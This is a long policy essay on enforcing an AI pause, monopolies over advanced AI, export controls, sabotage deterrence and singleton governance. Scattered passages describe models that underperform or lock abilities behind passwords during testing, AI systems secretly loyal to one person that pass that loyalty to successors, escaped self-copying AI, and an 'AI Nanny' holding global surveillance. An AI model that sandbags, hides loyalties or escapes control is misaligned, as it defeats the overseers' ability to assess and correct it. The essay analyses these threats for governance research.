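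In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in those two models and the ones they were based on, then added up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each improvement. The transformer's inventors, for example, used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or a 250th of the largest run that the draft would leave unreported.

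Barnett concludes that caps on computing are unlikely to slow progress dramatically by themselves. His method probably underestimates how much computing the research used, because papers rarely describe failed experiments and often leave it to others to check that an idea works in a large model. He also had no access to companies' secret methods. But researchers who were short of chips would probably waste less computing, so the minimum needed could be lower than the amount used.

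Developing new ideas has also been taking more hardware. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computing, the total computing used for each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would require hardware equivalent to around 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide. Researchers also need big clusters to weed out ideas that work only in small experiments, and some ideas may work only at large scale. For example, training models to reason step by step would plausibly not have worked on a model as small as GPT-2.

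This protects a pause less than it seems to. Anyone building the largest model in the world has to test ideas at that scale, but someone with a small hidden cluster needs only ideas that work on a small cluster, and can test them there. Barnett thinks strict caps might push researchers towards methods that work at small scale.

DeepSeek may be a partial example, because it worked under American restrictions on chip exports. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and its chief executive has said that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company. The restrictions evidently hurt DeepSeek but didn't stop it from improving its methods.

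If a pause can't prevent small experiments by controlling chips, it has to deter the people who would run them. The interviews, employment checks and penalties in the draft would therefore matter more as the pause went on.

### What if AI does the research?

Those measures work only while people do most of the research. Once AI systems can do it, there are fewer people to question and many more machines to check. One advantage is that, as Scher points out, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than that of scientists.

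Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. If that model could do AI research, inspectors would have to worry about any group of chips big enough to run it, years before better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model on so few. A small business or a rich hobbyist can own a few chips, so monitoring them would come close to the surveillance of private computers that Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

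AI systems that do AI research might weaken the compute limit much faster, unless they had too little computing power for experiments. An Epoch AI author suspects that this shortage would hold them back, but still gives something like a 15% chance that automated research would make AI a hundred thousand times more compute-efficient within a year. A capability that took 10^24 FLOP would then take 10^19, and no inspection system could adapt in time. A pause would make this less likely by denying these systems large computing clusters, provided it began before they had made much progress.

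### The case for acting early

*The Closing Window* is about governments that don't want a pause now but might want one later. Barnett lists fifteen ways they could lose that option. He rates four as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections, and six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. He rates the remaining five as almost impossible to reverse. They are continued algorithmic progress, a new way of building AI that needs far less computing, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help.

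Nobody can withdraw a training method once people know it, and proving that a model has been deleted is nearly as hard. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on many chips. A government that had deleted a dangerous model might therefore be unable to convince its rivals that it had done so.

Delay would also make the eventual regime more intrusive. For example, Barnett suggests that if companies learn to train dangerous models across many small sites, governments could ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. That would involve examining traffic from people who have nothing to do with AI. He also cites a RAND report on responses to an autonomous AI that has already escaped, which include measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and he thinks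 even those might fail.

His recommendations for the present are milder. Governments would track existing chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it, keep chip-making concentrated, and make developers report what their systems can do. He says this would cost relatively little. But he also wants new chips to stop working unless they can verify their location, which many owners would consider a large concession.

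Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and he takes this as a reason to act early. But for the same reason, nobody can be sure that the point hasn't already passed, or that it is near. A government could have heard this argument for acting early in 2020 and may hear it again in 2035. The argument is strongest for algorithms and dangerous models, where the losses are permanent, and weaker for hardware, because chips don't last for ever.

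### What could push the other way?

A ban would remove much of what drives the trend. Investors would leave a field whose products were illegal, and most researchers would find other work.

If research effort fell to a tenth of its earlier level, the top of Scher's speculative range, and progress slowed in proportion, the table's 6.3 years would become 63. But research usually has diminishing returns, so losing nine-tenths of the researchers might slow progress by much less than nine-tenths. If the remaining tenth made a third as much progress as the whole field had, the 6.3 years would become about 19. Progress may also speed up briefly at the start, as people try out published ideas that they never had time to test.

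Chip failures would help the enforcers. The draft would let the Executive Council limit chip production to roughly what is needed to replace old chips, and Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years. If half the chips in a hidden stock failed every four years and couldn't be replaced, the stock would shrink by about 16% a year.

While methods improve threefold a year, the loss of chips hardly matters, because the surviving chips could still do 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. If a ban cut progress to a tenth of its old pace, methods would improve by only about 12% a year, and the hidden stock of chips would become about 6% less dangerous each year. If the ban cut progress only to a third, the stock would become about 21% more dangerous each year. The danger would stay constant if methods improved by about 19% a year.

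The failure rate in this example is invented and may be too high. Data centres often replace chips because better ones are available, and that reason would disappear if nobody could design better ones. A careful owner might keep a hidden cluster running for much longer. Home computers are a separate problem, because factories would keep making them unless governments restricted them too.

Monitoring could also become less intrusive over time. Scher and colleagues expect that chips able to report reliably on their own use would take two to five years to develop. Governments could then rely less on on-site inspectors and might let owners keep their chips where they are.

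The burden would therefore rise every year under a pause that controlled chips but left research alone. The Compute Pause Button has this weakness. With threefold progress a year, a limit ten times higher than MIRI's would lose its advantage in about two years. The burden would also rise if AI systems capable of research had spread before the pause began, or if somebody leaked a dangerous model.

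The surveillance needed would level off if the authorities could keep progress down to roughly the rate at which hidden chips wear out. They would still have to watch researchers and the declared data centres, but they wouldn't have to keep searching for ever smaller clusters. The surveillance needed could fall if progress nearly stopped, hidden hardware aged and wasn't replaced, and reliable monitoring chips took over from inspectors.

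The last outcome is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. It depends on how much a few determined people could discover in secret, which nobody has measured. Barnett's finding about small experiments is a reason to expect that a tenth of the research effort would produce more than a tenth of the discoveries. A government planning a pause of several decades should assume that the surveillance burden will grow unless the research ban works very well. It should also assume that the ban will work best if it starts while people still do most of the research.

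## What would it take to keep advanced AI in one set of hands?

A monopoly lets one project continue while everyone else has to stop, whereas a pause requires every country to give up the same thing. The monopoly's owner can therefore expect much less help from the people it needs to watch. The owner also has to guard a far more powerful system that other people would like to steal, and that a successful pause would keep from being built.

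The idea has official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the recommendation and argue against it. They think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

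### Three versions of monopoly

Barnett and Scher describe a national project in which the US government could nationalize AI companies, partner with them, or champion one developer. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years, a share that would be roughly $150 billion a year today.

A coalition has more members but still excludes its rivals. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that democracies jointly secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them.

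A joint project could include the rivals themselves. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

| Version | Who may build | Who has to be kept out | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government and the companies it takes over | Rival states, allies' own projects, domestic companies that won't join, terrorists | Compulsion at home; export controls, secrecy and force abroad |
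| Coalition | A leading state and its partners | Rival states, and partners who leave | Shared export controls, shared benefits, military superiority |
| Joint project | One international laboratory | Every other laboratory, including its members' own | A worldwide ban with one exemption, and inspections |

CERN is a poor model for a monopoly, though people often call the third version a "CERN for AI". CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, and its members can run their own accelerators.

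William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a model for governing advanced AI. Eleven countries founded the consortium in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The United States held about 61% of it at first, so it kept control while its partners got a share of the business. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat could operate alongside a competitor, but a monopoly on superintelligence would end if a rival built its own.

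Even a national monopoly on advanced AI would need allies, because ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. If the Netherlands and Taiwan let the two companies sell to everyone, American export controls would achieve little.

### Getting ahead

A national project might coerce Americans first. Barnett and Scher suggest that the government could attract AI companies with money, computing power and help with security, or compel them under laws such as Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritize government orders. The government would also have to prohibit any project that refused to join.

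The government would then need to know how far ahead it was. Testing a rival's models is unreliable, because developers can make a model underperform or lock its best abilities behind a password. Nobody knows how to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, either. A government that underestimated its lead might take unnecessary risks to go faster, and one that overestimated it might be overtaken.

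Denying chips to rivals can lengthen the lead, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rival can match what the leader has today in about two years. If it falls 16-fold a year, the rival needs only ten months. These figures assume that both sides have the same methods and that the rival never gets more chips. Export controls therefore delay rivals, and the monopolist has to use that delay to end the competition in some other way.

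### How well do export controls hold?

The United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips had still reached China by the end of 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). If the lower figure is right and the chips are as fast as H100s, they could do about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in three months at 40% of their top speed, or about 300 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. This is an upper limit for the lower figure, because no single company is likely to own all the chips and some may be slower.

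At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, that many chips would be worth $9 billion to $50 billion. The government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). The penalties can be severe, but a smuggler could reasonably expect to avoid them.

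Enforcement is also slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department flagged Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for possibly diverting chips. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises in June. In November 2026 the government announced a criminal investigation but no charges. Megaspeed says it has obeyed the law. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* describes Nvidia as a witness rather than a target, and Nvidia says it has complied with export controls. Investigators still depend on records from Nvidia, which makes money by selling the chips.

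Officials also disagree about how strict to be. According to El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed*, the Treasury had pressed for months to blacklist Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department had the final say. President Trump acknowledged that his Treasury and Commerce secretaries disagreed about closing a loophole that lets China use advanced chips in other countries' data centres. He said one wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a confrontation, and that he found both views acceptable.

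The Commerce Department has since said it will require licences for advanced chips shipped to five countries, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether such companies could use the exception depends on how the rule defines a headquarters.

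These controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, which helps a government stay ahead but is far from enough to make it the only owner of advanced AI.

### Keeping the secrets in

A thief who copied the finished model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, not to train it. The United States has no clear strategy for deterring foreign governments from such theft, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions.

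Many thefts could begin with an employee. As an invented example, suppose a project has 5,000 staff with access to the weights, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of at least one theft would be 39% in the first year and over 99% within a decade. For a 90% chance of avoiding theft for a decade, the yearly risk from each person would have to be below about one in 475,000. No background check can ensure a risk that low, so the project would have to give very few people access, make it physically hard to copy the weights, and monitor everyone who came near them.

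Research secrets are harder to guard because people carry them in their heads. Barnett and Scher suggest making the project's employees report their international travel, and ask when the government should restrict open publication of models and research. The project might also have to control where researchers work after they leave.

Suppliers would need watching too. In December 2026, members of Congress were asking whether a spying operation had targeted Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. He says he doesn't believe he gave away sensitive information. A monopolist whose rivals wanted its chips probably couldn't treat an executive's private life as his own business, as an ordinary company can.

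### Finding rivals who are hiding

A monopolist has to spy on its rivals because they have no reason to allow inspections, which governments permit under an agreed pause. The methods Barnett and Scher list include tracking data centres and chips, hacking, recruiting informants, stealing models to test them, and noticing when well-known researchers stop publishing or disappear from public view.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the easiest things to count, such as chips and data centres, don't reliably reveal progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had made up for less hardware. A government could also make the opposite mistake and attack a harmless project because it thought chips stockpiled for a national cloud service were meant for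 building superintelligence.

Spying can also make matters worse. If an agent steals a rival's research to find out how advanced it is, the agent's side can then use that research, and the rival can't tell whether the theft was meant to assess its progress or to copy its work.

Published models might provide some evidence of chip smuggling without any spying. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee quoted by The Blaze, claims that a model's weights retain traces of the type of chip that trained it, and that these traces show four leading Chinese developers used banned Nvidia chips. If other researchers confirm the method, it would help expose smuggling, but only by companies that publish their weights.

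### Where denial turns into force

A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival without acting outside its own territory, but once the rival has enough chips, stopping it means interfering with equipment in another country.

To shut down its rivals, the project would need what Barnett and Scher call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning military superiority so great that nobody could resist. They ask whether it would be enough to destroy other countries' nuclear weapons and AI hardware, and whether a demonstration of strength or a credible promise to share the benefits could make force unnecessary.

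The monopolist might never gain the advantage. Barnett and Scher list several ways the project could fail, including that superintelligence doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's attempts to find every submarine or shoot down every missile. In that case the monopolist would be too afraid of retaliation to bomb a data centre in Russia or China, even with the best AI in the world.

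Rivals also have a reason to act before the advantage exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that builds a superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and that everyone may die if it doesn't. Other powerful states will therefore want to sabotage the project, first by secretly disrupting its training and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage will deter states from openly seeking a monopoly. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

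In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the theory against its critics. They say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. They also think such a project would be easy to attack, because its data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. To keep the peace, they want states to agree on steps of escalation, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their projects in ways that would alarm rivals. A monopolist would struggle to avoid such protection, since keeping rivals out requires very good security.

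### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that deterrence needs a line the other side can see. Hendrycks has suggested that states draw it at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. Abecassis thinks that is dangerously late, because those systems might reach superintelligence before a foreign government noticed and responded. Companies will also automate their research gradually, so no single step will obviously justify an attack.

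He also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore an earlier one if somebody corrupts the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. A state that expects to win permanent dominance might accept a delay, and its rivals would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

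Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would be long enough to intervene. They add that vague threats can deter. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit is.

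Hendrycks and Khoja have more trouble with an objection they quote from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). The objection is that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme rivals destroy, so it may as well try. They answer that the threat is useful even if the state carries on, because the state has to spend money on defence and reveals its intentions. That is true, but a threat that only slows a bid for monopoly is much weaker than one that prevents it.

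*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect less restraint than in the Cold War. Suppose a nuclear first strike wins a prize worth V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, which has probability π. If it fails, retaliation does damage D, and the attack costs I in either case. Striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If an attack has a cost of 1 and failure adds damage of 100, the prize has to be worth more than 102 when the chance of success is even, and more than 910 when it is one in ten. Well-hidden missiles lower that chance, so a country that has them can make an attack unattractive even if the prize is very large.

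In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser is too weak to retaliate, so fear of retaliation doesn't restrain the leader. Holding back isn't safe either, because a state that stops may still suffer if its rival carries on and loses control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, since states would attack a rival's project before it finished. But MAIM then depends on sabotage working well, which Abecassis doubts.

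Both sides of this debate expect rivals to have strong reasons to interfere. Anyone attempting a monopoly would have to plan for sabotage, whether or not the threat of it would be enough to deter them.

Reassurance might lower the danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not abuse them if it gained a decisive advantage. They might still fear American superiority, but not enough to start a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises would reassure Russia, for example. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that conflict over AI would be less attractive.

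### Keeping the project from its own leaders

If the project did keep everybody else out, the people in charge of its system would be the best placed to misuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger, starting from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems did those jobs, people might be able to seize power without that help.

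A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could train systems that appear to follow the law but secretly serve one person. Since AI systems will probably help build their successors, those systems could pass on their hidden loyalty, perhaps to military systems that other people trust. A small group could use its exclusive access to superhuman skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design to outmanoeuvre everyone else. A monopoly restricts that access by design, though the group with access need not be tiny.

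Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, preventing any insider from altering a model alone, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Legislators and courts, for instance, could then have AI advisers as good as the president's.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence for this is mostly an argument about incentives. The argument assumes AI that can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler now depends on. That assumption isn't far-fetched, because the project aims to build AI at least that capable.

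Secrecy and oversight conflict to some extent, since every outside auditor is another person who could leak. In the earlier example, giving 500 auditors the same access as the 5,000 staff would raise the yearly chance of theft from 39% to 42%. That small increase in risk is worth accepting for protection against a coup, so a project would need a much better reason than this to refuse outside oversight on security grounds.

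### One project or several?

Barnett and Scher, who oppose the race, still see some advantages in a single project. It could apply the same safeguards everywhere, limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, and combine the country's chips and researchers to extend its lead. If its leaders decided the work was too dangerous, they would have fewer developers to stop. Barnett and Scher also suggest that centralization may be crucial for the state to keep its monopoly on violence.

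In Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several companies can check one another, and a customer or government that distrusts one can turn to another. Hadshar and Davidson were less sure about the effects on racing and security. Merging American companies would end the race between them but might alarm China into racing harder. A government might protect one site better than several, but a single project would be a very attractive target for spies, and the government could help several companies with their security without merging them.

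On this evidence, the security case for a single project is weak, and the argument that it would slow the race depends on a guess about how China would react. The concern about concentration of power is better founded, because centralizing AI development directly puts control of it in fewer hands.

A joint international project would handle some of these problems better. If the United States and China both belonged, each would have less reason to sabotage it, and neither president could control it without the other government's consent. But everyone outside the project would be under a global ban, which would require nearly as much enforcement as a pause. The members would also have to watch one another, because each would fear that the other's researchers would learn the project's methods and use them in a secret laboratory at home.

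### Would better AI mean less surveillance?

A supporter of monopoly might answer that most of this burden is temporary, because a side with superintelligence could leave enforcement to AI and would no longer need many inspectors. Barnett and Scher ask how much interference in other countries would keep the world stable after a national project succeeds, and give AI-enabled surveillance as an example. They add that the project could leave this question to its superintelligent systems.

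Part of the saving would be real. If the classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged one query in a million instead of one in 10,000, its false alarms would fall from 100,000 a day to 1,000. If it could also resolve those cases itself, no official would have to read anyone's conversations.

Even a superintelligence would need information from sales records, sensors, intercepted messages or informants to find a hidden data centre. It might draw better conclusions from less information, but people who expect a very clever enforcer will also hide more carefully. Enforcement would certainly require less human labour.

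The need for labour has been one of the main limits on surveillance. The Stasi employed about 91,000 people to watch some 16 million, or one for every 180 citizens. At that ratio, watching 8.3 billion people would take about 46 million officers. That workforce would be expensive, and many of its members would talk, object or refuse an order. AI could carry out equally extensive surveillance with far fewer people who knew about it or could obstruct it. This would save the monopolist money and remove the same human check whose loss makes an AI-enabled coup possible.

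How much the monopolist has to watch depends on what it fears. If it only wants to avoid being overtaken, it can ignore small laboratories and track a few large rivals, which should get easier as its lead grows. If it thinks anyone who builds a superintelligence might lose control of it and kill everybody, it has to prevent anyone else from building even one, so it must search for ever smaller computing clusters, as enforcing a pause would require. In that case, the burden would fall only if the monopolist's own AI could defend the world against a hostile superintelligence, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

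Any help the AI system gave with enforcement would also come late. While still building it, the monopolist would have to rely on export officials, spies and perhaps bombers, and this is when its rivals would have the strongest reasons to resist.

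## What would a singleton have to enforce, and against whom?

If a monopolist got through that period with no rival left that could threaten it, it would be a singleton. Under Bostrom's definition, it would need the power to stop any challenge to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory, but it wouldn't have to use that power often.

A singleton could be a dominant state, a world government founded by agreement, an AI that governments put in charge, or a treaty that enforces itself. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes two countries that design all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty between them, and each verifies that the other has done the same. If every country joined, and the treaty settled the disputes that now lead to wars, the result would be a singleton with no government above the others. Countries can't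 make such a treaty yet, because inspectors would have to work out reliably from an AI's weights what it will do, and nobody knows how.

None of these forms requires everyone to want the same things. In a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds. He later compared it to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue their own aims under one set of laws. In his view, the essential property of every singleton is the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that all sides would like to stop but none dares to leave.

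### How long is the list of forbidden acts?

Singletons could differ enormously in how much they control. The table runs from the narrowest to the widest.

| Scope | What the singleton enforces | Whom it has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | No rival army or superintelligence, and no unauthorized settlement of space | States, large companies, and AI systems it doesn't control |
| A short list of bans | The same, plus no weapons of mass destruction and no wars between states | Also anyone who could make such a weapon |
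| Guardianship | The same, plus no technology that threatens its plans, and a duty to provide for people's needs | Also researchers and inventors in most fields |
| Daily life | Rules on work, speech, belief and family | Everyone |

The first row includes space because people who left Earth could found a civilization strong enough to come back and fight. Bostrom wouldn't call a government of the whole Earth a singleton if independent colonies were within reach.

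The vulnerable world hypothesis supports little beyond the second row. According to Bostrom (2019), it gives a reason, which other reasons may outweigh, to create global institutions that can prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the most dangerous technologies, and deal with the worst environmental problems. These institutions would not need the power to make states cooperate on many other issues. People could still live in countries with different laws, taxes and religions, and most might rarely think about the global institutions.

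### Must it watch everyone to enforce a short list?

A singleton that only wants to stay in power may need little surveillance. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance that can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes. It would easily notice anyone raising an army big enough to resist it. Anyone who wanted to destroy it would have to destroy its copies all over the world. It could probably tolerate criticism, because it wouldn't depend on people's loyalty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about hacking, because an attack on a centralized system might do worldwide damage that a decentralized world would escape.

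Protecting people is harder than protecting the institution. A singleton with copies of itself on every continent would survive the destruction of a city, but the city's inhabitants wouldn't. If it promises that nobody will ever release an engineered pathogen, it has to find every plotter. Monitoring most people isn't enough for that, and it may have to monitor everyone. Suppose it monitors 99% of the world's population, and 8,000 people are planning mass murder. If the plotters were spread evenly, about 80 of them would be among the 83 million people it didn't monitor. But if they could find the gaps in surveillance and move there, they could all escape monitoring.

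Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that any civilization wanting to avoid imminent destruction would have to deal with such weapons, so the burden isn't specific to permanent rule. That's fair if the danger is real. But if 200 governments each watched their own citizens, no single government would hold all the recordings, as a singleton would.

How much the singleton has to watch depends on whether the forbidden act requires something that is easy to monitor. To ban wars, it could watch armies, which are large and hard to hide. To ban rival superintelligences, it could watch chips, but only as long as training one takes thousands of chips. Banning even a single act could require something like the High-tech Panopticon if anyone could do it in a kitchen.

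A singleton could also monitor people closely while forbidding very little. An AI might watch every home, intervene a few times a year, and never tell any official what it had seen. People would then have privacy from one another but not from the enforcer, and they would have to trust that the list of forbidden acts stayed short.

Many of those a singleton watched might be AIs, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a world with AGI will by default contain far more AI systems than humans. An AI loyal to the singleton might not understand what a much more capable one was doing, so the singleton might have to prohibit every AI more capable than its own. Even a very permissive singleton might therefore impose a permanent pause on everyone else's AI development.

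### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) sketched a possible singleton run by a machine. He wanted to delay the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He argued that people can't halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that governments are losing the ability to keep track of it. He thought a permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable, so he proposed a temporary guardian.

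The Nanny would be moderately more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings. Its programmers would give it goals, including these:

- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
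- help to abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of things like food, water and housing
- avoid changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence
- avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misunderstood its goals
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

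This goes far beyond a short list of bans. The rule about majorities also protects people less than it seems. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60% of humanity, about 5 billion people, opposed.

The last goal is odd for a temporary guardian. Goertzel chose the name "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up, but this one would hand people over to a more intelligent guardian. If nobody had solved the hard problems after 200 years, he suggests that people might launch it again for another couple of hundred years. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a version that would prevent the Singularity for ever.

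Goertzel accepts that installing the Nanny would take a sort of world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now, or somebody would have to install it without asking everyone else. The developers might secretly program it to obey only them, so he would prefer an open, international and democratic project. If somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, nobody could undo the mistake, and his whole reply to that objection is "Oops." He calls the idea odious, but he also finds government odious and considers it necessary.

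A Nanny AI might also be too hard to build safely. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programmers would first have to solve most, if not all, of the problems of making a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligence that reliably respects human values. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier because it wouldn't have to preserve its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. That removes one very hard problem, but programmers would still have to specify its goals, which he admits they couldn't do perfectly, and make sure it accepted correction. With control of the world's robot factories, a Nanny that misunderstood its goals could do as much harm as the technologies it was supposed to prevent.

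### How could an institution last for millions of years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would let people build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for far longer than two hundred years, lasting millions of years and plausibly trillions.

The institution would first have to preserve its original purpose. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. The founders of an AGI-based institution could discuss many difficult cases with an AGI until it understood what they meant, then store it as a file. Keeping several copies would protect the file from damage. Suppose there are three copies, and each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of changing in a year, which would be terrible for real hardware. If the institution compares the copies every year and sets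 each bit to the majority value, the chance of getting a particular bit wrong in a given year is about one in 3,400. With 11 copies, it's about one in 2 billion. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would spread them around the world to keep one disaster from destroying them all.

Its AI systems would then have to act faithfully on those values, and keep doing so as they learned. Nobody has solved this problem, known as alignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a lasting institution would need to solve only a relatively easy version, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without competitors could use slow, expensive methods. To stop values from drifting, it could frequently reset its systems to a thoroughly tested state. It could also have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, let many copies vote, and consult an unchanged original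 to settle hard questions. It could keep the systems away from any argument that kept changing their values. A very cautious institution might stop philosophy or technological progress altogether.

Finally, a singleton would have to prevent anything else from destroying it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that rate stayed constant, a civilization would last about a million years on average. An institution made of machines should last longer, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills plants. Machines don't need food and can run on nuclear power. Loyal AI systems would far outnumber human rebels and disloyal AI systems.

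Aliens are the main exception. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson expects a power that dominated Earth to face competition from other civilizations in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever" isn't at issue. That's a reasonable correction to the word, but it wouldn't help anyone who lived under a bad singleton before then.

The argument makes three large assumptions: AGI, a workable solution to the alignment problem, and an institution that already dominates the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose, for example, that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it. They consider the parts about storage and defence solid, but are less certain that AI systems would stay faithful, since they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions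 of years on Earth, because it could do so by stopping all change. They think it is more likely than not that stability for a trillion years is possible, leaving aliens aside.

They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution, that it would be feasible as soon as AGI existed, or that it would be good. Permanently adopting bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but they think some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run. Even if the institution allowed change by democratic vote, voters would have no way to make the enforcer respect the result.

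### What used to bring rulers down

No government has lasted anything like that long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why past failures may be a poor guide. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it, and a singleton would have no other countries to fear. New technologies have also changed which values and groups could win, but a power far enough ahead of everyone else could adopt those technologies itself.

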